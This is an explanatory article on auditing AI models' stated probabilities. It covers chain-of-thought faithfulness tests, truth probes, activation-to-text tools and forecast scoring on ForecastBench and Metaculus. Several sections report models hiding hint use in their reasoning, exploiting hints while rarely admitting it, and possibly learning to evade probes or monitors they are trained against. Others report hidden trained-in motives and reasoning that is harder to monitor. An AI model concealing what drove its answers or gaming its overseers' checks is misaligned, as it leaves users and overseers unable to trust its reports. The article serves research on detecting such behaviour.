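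Money is one obstacle. According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a smaller test, fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data, could still show whether the approach improves accuracy and safety. The full design starts from random weights instead, so that the Predictor doesn't inherit goals from a model that learned to imitate people.

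## Checking whether the stated reasons produced the probability

A language model can reach a probability one way and then give a convincing but different explanation for it. For example, it might forecast rain from satellite images but cite the barometer as its reason. The Scientist AI design would avoid this by calculating its answer from the stated steps. Today's models produce both the probability and the reasons from the same unreadable network, so an auditor has to change something, such as a stated reason, and check whether the probability changes too.

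| What the auditor does | Access needed | Result that counts against the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a hint or a false source | Text only | The answer follows it, but the explanation doesn't mention it |
| Removes, reverses or supplies a stated reason | Text only | The probability moves no more than after an irrelevant edit |
| Compares stated confidence with the model's other answers | Text only | The answer changes but the confidence doesn't |
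| Makes the model answer without reasoning | Control over the start of the reply | The answer and the probability stay the same |
| Edits the network's internal activity | The weights | Changing what the stated reason refers to has no effect |

### Adding a hint or a false source

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model acknowledged them in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

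Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. The five kinds that consisted of text, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, made models switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, and a claim that they had picked the same answer before 35.5% of the time.

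These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the judge was more lenient. When Young scored the same cases with keyword rules and a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

Users who see only the final reply are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A short reply may omit the hint only for brevity, but its reader still doesn't learn what decided the answer.

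An auditor can check the stated reasons for a forecast by planting a false news story among the articles the model reads. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from a set of articles, by adding one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%. The model relied on false evidence far too often, but its explanations would usually have let a careful reader find the bad source.

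### Removing or supplying a reason

Suppose a model gives a claim a 94% probability and cites two independent reports, as in the five-line program. If an auditor removes one report, the probability should fall to 67%. If it stays at 94%, the explanation is wrong about that report. But if the model treated the second report as a copy of the first, it should give 67% whether it has one report or both. An auditor who suspects that two reasons overlap therefore has to remove both, which should return the probability to the prior of 20%.

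Sarfati and colleagues removed 1,303 real articles, one at a time. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two replies to the same prompt. Some of these movements may be due to chance, because each probability was an average over only three replies. If stated probabilities typically vary by 10 points from one reply to the next, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 8 points.

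An auditor can also supply information that the model's stated reason describes as missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which film's director had died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six options, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi supplied this information by adding a false sentence saying that the director died in 2010. As a control, Rastogi instead added a sentence about a season of Chilean football.

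| Sentence added to the rejected film's profile | Film chosen | Probability of the rejected film |
|---|---|---|
| None | *Nootrukku Nooru* | 0.055 |
| The director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* | 0.079 |
| Chilean football | *Nootrukku Nooru* | 0.089 |

Only the relevant sentence changed the written choice, so the stated reason passes the test there. It fails on the probability, which Rastogi measured by making the model answer with a single letter. The relevant sentence raised the probability by 0.024, but the football sentence, which was the control, raised it by 0.034. Without the control, the 0.024 increase would have looked like weak support for the explanation.

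The wider results are mixed too. In a run with three models and four options per question, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant one 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically significant in three other models, or in the first three when they had six options. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to one the model hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact the model called missing, an error anyone can find by reading the profile.

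### Comparing confidence with answers

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) pressured vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to change their answers. Three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer, yet its stated confidence stayed about the same. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence fell from 98.2% to 97.8%, although only 918 of its 1,658 cases had a usable confidence both before and after. No model's average confidence changed by more than 8 percentage points in any condition.

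A model that moves from 98% on one answer to 98% on another has multiplied the odds of the second answer by at least 2,401. Three independent assertions that the second answer is right would justify this only if each were about 13 times as likely when that answer is right as when it is wrong. Identical assertions may be copies of one another, in which case they provide less evidence than independent ones.

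Disagreement among sampled answers is harder to interpret. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.6, the share of Eternis-Forecaster's replies that gave its most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while its stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy also stayed near 37%, so the model was overconfident at every temperature, but the growing disagreement was not a reason to lower its confidence further. A better test keeps the temperature fixed and checks whether confidence is lower on questions where the answers disagree more.

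*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models gave when they answered the same question in opposite ways under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning remained very similar, and only the final statement of what had decided the answer changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, though two of the other models had six or fewer pairs of opposite answers to compare.

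Other experiments edit the reasoning and ask for the confidence again. *ReFIne* (2025) trained models to judge their own reasoning, then inserted errors into it without changing the final answer. Stated confidence fell for every model size and set of questions, which is evidence that the confidence depends on the text. But it may depend on superficial parts of the text. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that adding or suppressing phrases associated with confidence shifted the model's confidence, and that the length of the reasoning didn't explain the shift. An auditor should therefore corrupt a step without changing the level of certainty it expresses.

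### Answering without the reasoning

If the written reasoning produces the forecast, removing it should change the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger, 32-billion-weight forecaster an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately. On the main test set, its answer matched the one it gave most often after full reasoning 67% of the time, and its stated confidence on each question was nearly the same as with reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

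So for most of these questions, the model's forecast was already determined before it wrote any reasons. The reasons could still accurately describe how it reached the forecast, since it may have used the same articles while reading them. Researchers can test this by removing an article, but not by removing the reasoning.

### Probes for truth and correctness

With the weights, a researcher can record a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe turns a list of activations x into a probability:

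P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on answers already marked right or wrong, without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues' best probe for the 8-billion-parameter forecaster had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. The AUROCs were almost identical (0.756 and 0.758), so recalibrating the stated confidence might have removed the difference in ECE. When they recalibrated stated confidence in a maths experiment, it had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

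They also describe the probe as a lie detector. In the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. This makes the probe useful as a warning, but "lie detector" overstates what it does. The probe estimates whether the answer will be right, and can't identify the article that mattered. Its estimate may also vary with chance differences between replies, as the stated probability does.

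Probes for truth can also mistake common statements for true ones, so they don't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If researchers train a probe on statements about capital cities, nearly all the true statements will also be common, so a probe that detects what people often write will score almost as well as one that detects truth. The two will differ only on popular mistakes, such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney". If the people who labelled the statements share a mistake, testing the probe against their labels won't reveal the mistake.

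Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how a network could learn such a signal from frequency alone. They trained small networks on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The networks came to represent the two kinds of pair differently, because recognising that the first statement is false helps to predict the second. "True" here meant only the answer that usually followed a given subject. Recognising a false statement can similarly help to predict real text. In a collection of news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

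A consistent mistake may be especially hard to separate from the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% that would match their share of the training data. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size tested. Krestnikov measured the models' outputs and did not use probes, but a network that gives the truth no more probability than a consistent error may not represent the two differently either.

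A probe can also stop working when the model reads documents. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) computed a direction from the difference between activations for true and false completions in four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. Adding a relevant passage turned that direction by nearly 90 degrees in the early layers and by less in the middle ones, but the angle never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned it further than passages that agreed. An auditor monitoring a model that answers from documents should train and test the probe on that kind of input.

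The same analysis is also worth running on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for such a network. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

### How a network computes its stated confidence

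A probe shows that information is present, and an intervention shows whether the model uses it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, intervened mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which had to state its confidence in answers it had already given to trivia questions. They found that the line break immediately after the answer plays a central part:

- Adding the activation pattern typical of high or low confidence there raised or lowered the stated confidence. Doing the same one token later had no effect.
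- Copying the activations there from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- Preventing the final step from reading the line break changed about 21% of the confidence ratings. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

The network reaches the line break before it processes the request for a confidence rating, so it must have computed much of the rating while answering. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so the rating reflects more than how probable the wording was.

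If a model gives its answer and confidence before explaining that confidence, the explanation can't have caused the number. These experiments cast doubt on whether an explanation written just before the number would affect it much, but they didn't include written reasoning. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, information about confidence was also spread through the chain of thought, and disrupting only the line break had no clear effect.

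Probes could decode information about correctness and confidence at many positions where interventions had no effect, including the token after the line break. A probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model relies on the information the probe decodes. A signal that the model does rely on can also be a weak predictor of correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions predicted its stated confidence, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

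### Introspection and translation into text

Researchers can test a model's reports about itself by inserting a known pattern into its activations and asking whether it can detect anything. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* summarises a 2025 paper on this as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that models can sometimes report the content of an inserted pattern. Detecting an inserted pattern is a different skill from identifying which article raised a forecast from 40% to 60%. An auditor could test for that skill by asking the model how much each article affected the forecast, then comparing its answers with how the forecast changes when each article is removed.

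Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method describes a model's activations without relying on the model's own reports. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The unrecovered variation could include whatever determines a particular probability.

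The researchers test a description of the model's activations by editing it, converting the edit into a change in activations, and applying that change to the model. In one example, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet on "rabbit". When they replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and applied the change, the new ending appeared about half the time, so the description had identified something that influenced the output.

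In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

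The descriptions can also include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a reader can catch this kind of error by checking the original text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. When an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, the tool raised the auditor's success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. The tool has also revealed models' unwritten suspicions that they were being tested.

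In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable and already supports monitors Anthropic uses in production. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

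Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, deleting or corrupting the written steps will reveal less about what produced a probability.

### Training on how explanations look

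If a developer tries to solve the problem by rewarding explanations that mention every influence, or that a judge finds convincing, a model can earn the reward by learning what a good explanation looks like, without changing how it reaches its answers.

Suppose that models with faithful explanations acknowledge a hint 90% of the time and other models do so 20% of the time. If half of all models have faithful explanations, an acknowledgment raises the probability that a model's explanations are faithful from 50% to 82%. After training that rewards acknowledgments, the rates might be 95% and 90%. The explanations would look better, but an acknowledgment would raise the probability only to 51%, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from it.

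The same problem arises if developers train a model against a probe or a translation tool, because the model may learn to keep problems from showing up in the tool's output. An auditor therefore needs some tests that were not used in training. Explanations can also be unfaithful when training doesn't reward them. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and others, reinforcement learning on results alone taught models to exploit hints, but as Young recounts, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

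## Scoring probabilities against what happens

Changing a model's inputs can show which evidence moved a forecast, but not whether the forecast was good. Judging that requires comparing many forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of elections, wars or interest rates can be checked against far fewer outcomes than weather forecasts can, so the comparison needs more careful planning.

### Running the test

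1. Write the questions before anyone forecasts, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.
2. Choose the scoring rule, the baselines for comparison and the treatment of missing forecasts, so that nobody can gain by skipping hard questions.
3. Record each probability with its date, somewhere the forecaster can't change it later.
4. Wait for the deadlines to pass, then apply the rules.
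5. Score the forecasts and report how much the score could have varied by luck.

The online forecasting platform Metaculus ran a test like this from January to April 2026, comparing AI forecasting systems (bots) with ten professional forecasters. A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. The professionals had three days per question, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions. Of the 297 left, the professionals had also answered 99. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots using only the other questions, so lucky guesses on the 99 questions used for the comparison couldn't get a bot onto the team.

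Scoring forecasts before the deadline can bias the result. A question like "Will the central bank cut rates by December?" can resolve to yes in June but can't resolve to no until December. If an auditor scores only the questions that have resolved by June, yes answers will be too common and even a calibrated forecaster's probabilities will look too low.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is right only 85% of the time when it says 90%. If the model is in fact calibrated, its accuracy on n such cases will vary around 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1)/√n, or 0.3/√n. The auditor concludes that something is wrong if the observed accuracy is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 90%, which happens by luck about 5% of the time. If the true accuracy is 85%, the observed accuracy varies around 85% with a standard deviation of 0.357/√n. To have an 80%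 chance of catching the error (80% power), the auditor needs

0.05 = (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.357)/√n,

which gives n ≈ 316.

| True accuracy when the model says 90% | Cases needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86 |
| 85% | 316 |
| 88% | 1,855 |

These are cases at a single confidence level. If the model assigns 90% confidence on a tenth of its questions, the auditor needs about 3,200 questions to get 316 at that level.

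Checking the probabilities of rare events takes even more data. If an event has probability r in each case, the chance of never seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 cases without an event show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 0.1%. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster in each case at one in a million when it is really one in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 cases will include no disaster, and so no evidence of the model's error.

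Both calculations assume independent cases. If questions come in groups of m and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 questions are worth about 55.

The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for them on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market where traders' bets set the probabilities. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished.

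About 0.011 of the 0.015 lead came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. In each state, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. One correct judgment about the national mood could account for all three. If the Democrat had lost Iowa alone, the lead would have shrunk to about 0.004.

### What ECE gets wrong

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives half its answers 60% confidence and the other half 80%, and 70% of the answers in each half are correct. If each confidence level has its own bin, the ECE is 0.10. If a single bin covers 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

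Narrow bins avoid this cancellation but leave fewer cases in each, so chance gaps between confidence and accuracy raise the ECE more. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs, so a bin that is too high by luck can't offset one that is too low. For a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy near 80%, the average gap in a bin of n cases is about 0.32/√n. Such a model would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.02 on 2,000 questions. Comparing the ECEs of two models therefore requires knowing how many questions and bins were used for each.

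Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the part of the error expected from luck. For a bin of n cases with stated probability p and observed accuracy o, it estimates the squared error as

(o − p)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

If 85 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence are right, the corrected squared gap is 0.0025 − 0.0013 = 0.0012, equivalent to a gap of about 3.5 percentage points instead of 5. The estimate can be negative when the observed gap is smaller than chance would usually produce. Reporting those negative values as zero would bring back some of the bias.

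Subtracting the error due to chance doesn't stop errors within a bin from cancelling. Kumar, Liang and Ma found that this cancellation made binned measurements understate the error of temperature scaling and similar methods, which can output any number between 0 and 1. Their correction fits a smooth curve, then sorts its outputs into bins and replaces each output with the average for its bin. The system can then output only a few different probabilities, and an auditor can check each one.

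Other researchers have changed the bins instead. The reliability diagrams of Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan use isotonic regression to choose the bins from the data. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) removes the hard boundaries between bins and averages over nearby confidences.

All of these estimators miss errors that cancel between groups of questions, unless the auditor scores each group separately. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Someone who relied on the overall result would have trusted the forecasts in those areas too much.

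### The parity claim on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. Each round has 500 questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

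The evidence was a set of one-sided p-values. Each is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but this doesn't establish that accuracy is equal, because a test with very few questions would give high p-values for almost any pair of forecasters. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to say in advance how small a difference counts as parity, then show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

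The Forecasting Research Institute says that many of the intervals overlap substantially and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. On market questions, however, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that the statistical method for comparing them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

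Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this frozen human baseline. The superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they normally do better when they discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get multiple attempts. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the objection is sound.

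The human sample is also small. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that 39 superforecasters had made their predictions on one day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. AI entries had answered as many as 3,076 market questions, none of which were among the humans' questions.

Even the superforecasters' published score has moved. ForecastBench calculates a market index from the formula

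index = 100 × (1 − √(D + C)),

where D is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Their D stayed at −0.0173, but C rose by 37% as the pool came to include questions that the market predicted less well. A reader comparing the April and August leaderboards might think the superforecasters had got worse.

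### Against live professionals

The Metaculus tournaments answer the main objection to ForecastBench, because people and bots forecast the same new questions at about the same time. If a question resolves to yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the professionals gave 50% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 49.4%.

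| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and the interval in the last row. The summer gap is therefore estimated less precisely than the larger spring gap, and the data are compatible with a lead of around six points for either side. Judging by how much scores varied between questions in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions, rather than the 99 it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points.

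The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be due to luck. In July, Good Judgment could still say that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, made that out of date.

The comparison depends on which bots make up the team. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. On a combined leaderboard, individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. In a separate Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the agents.

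### What would copying have scored?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price with each market question, so a system can score well by repeating it. Let m be the price, p the forecast and y the outcome. The difference between the two Brier penalties is

(p − y)² − (m − y)².

If the available evidence justifies a probability of q, the squared error of a forecast p minus that of the market price m is, on average, (p − q)² − (m − q)². This difference is zero when the forecaster copies the price. A forecaster can do better than the market only if its forecasts are closer to q, on average, than the market's prices are.

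Dominus applied this comparison to 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without a correction, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which here limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts to 5%.

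ForecastBench scores entrants against the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so Dominus is not quite right to describe the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The older price is less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 for the newer one. Copying the older price would give an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three quarters, scored no higher than that, though this count doesn't account for luck. The newer price is still a fair comparison for systems that can look it up.

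The institute's own baseline models show that the unadjusted index can be misleading. Without the price, they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1. This large increase is not evidence of better forecasting, because copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Before the correction, Cassi's best entry and the superforecasters beat even the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had scored so well on market questions.

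A model's forecast may be close to the market price because the model copied it or because both reflect the same news. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, which makes copying likely but doesn't prove it. An auditor could show the model a false price and check whether its forecast moves toward that price. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system did as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions, and it wrote in its rationale for one forecast that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

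A system that forecasts less accurately than the market can still add information that the market price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of several AI agents on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. Suppose the market's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and the system's by 15, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. The mean squared errors are then 0.0100 and 0.0225, but the simple average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of 0.0081.

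The same comparison is worth making whenever a model receives somebody else's answer. If a hospital gives a model the doctor's provisional diagnosis, the hospital should calculate the score the model would get by repeating it, then check whether combining the doctor's and the model's judgments scores better.

### Leaks in tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so developers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events using only information available beforehand. Later information is hard to keep out, because the model may have learned the outcome in training or a search tool may return a page updated afterwards. Alur and colleagues call this leakage foreknowledge bias and built software to detect it in their system's searches.

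Even a small leak of answers can change which of two closely matched forecasters scores better. If a system with an average Brier score of 0.10 learns the answers to 5% of the questions, its score improves by about 0.005. That is roughly the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, after adjusting for question difficulty.

Alur and colleagues therefore also ran their system on open markets, whose outcomes nobody knew yet. It was again competitive with the market price, though on a modest number of questions. A live test rules out foreknowledge of the outcome, but it doesn't prevent copying.

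Both kinds of test can expose underconfidence as well as the overconfidence common in factual questions. Alur and colleagues found that language models forecasting events tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. They correct this with Platt scaling.

### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasters with a good record may become less accurate when the process they are forecasting speeds up. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps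 tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

A 5% forecast for an event that happens costs 0.90 on the Brier score and 3.0 on the log score. But one such miss is weak evidence of bad calibration, since a calibrated forecaster should see one in every 20 of them. More telling is that forecasts of AI progress have mostly been wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives several examples:

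- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They reached $100 billion by July.
- Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

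These misses aren't independent, because faster progress in AI would cause all of them. They are good evidence that forecasters misjudged the speed of progress, but weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast elections. Todd also lists forecasts that have held up so far, such as the forecast that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. He traces many of his own errors to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would continue and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

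More questions about the same trend would not have solved this, because the answers would all have depended on whether the acceleration continued. Alexander lists AI progress, conditional forecasts and causal forecasts as areas where skill on ordinary questions may not carry over.

The resolution rule can matter as much as the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, who gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027. His figure was that low because the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the median among the other forecasters. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, more than a year before the 2027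 deadline, but that solution can't meet the two-year condition before September 2028. If no earlier solution qualifies, Mayland's 2% will still get an excellent Brier score.

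## Checking probabilities when no outcome is known

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard where each week several AI models estimate the chances of various catastrophes. Nobody will be able to score most of these numbers for years. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, though at most one of those futures can happen. An auditor can still check such probabilities against each other.

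### A bet that can't lose

The rules of probability constrain the probabilities of related claims. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. The probability of "A and B" must also equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

Suppose that a model gives A a probability of 0.60, B given A 0.50, and both together 0.40. No pair of these numbers looks wrong, but 0.60 × 0.50 is only 0.30. An auditor who could bet against the model at its own probabilities would make three bets:

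- Sell it a bet on both for 0.40. The auditor pays 1 if both happen.
- Buy half a bet on A for 0.30, which pays 0.50 if A happens.
- Buy a conditional bet on B for 0.50, which pays 1 if both happen and refunds the 0.50 if A doesn't happen.

| Outcome | Joint bet | Half bet on A | Conditional bet | Auditor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.50 | 0.10 |
| A without B | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
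| No A | +0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

The auditor gains 0.10 whatever happens, so at least one of the three probabilities must be wrong, though the bets don't show which. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. An explicit probability model with exact inference is always coherent, because it computes every answer from the same assumptions.

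*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities with total stakes of 1. A profit of 0.01 means the model could become coherent by moving each of its probabilities by at most one percentage point. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. An opponent could guarantee a profit of 0.011 by splitting the stakes equally among bets on the three ranges.

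### How incoherent are the models?

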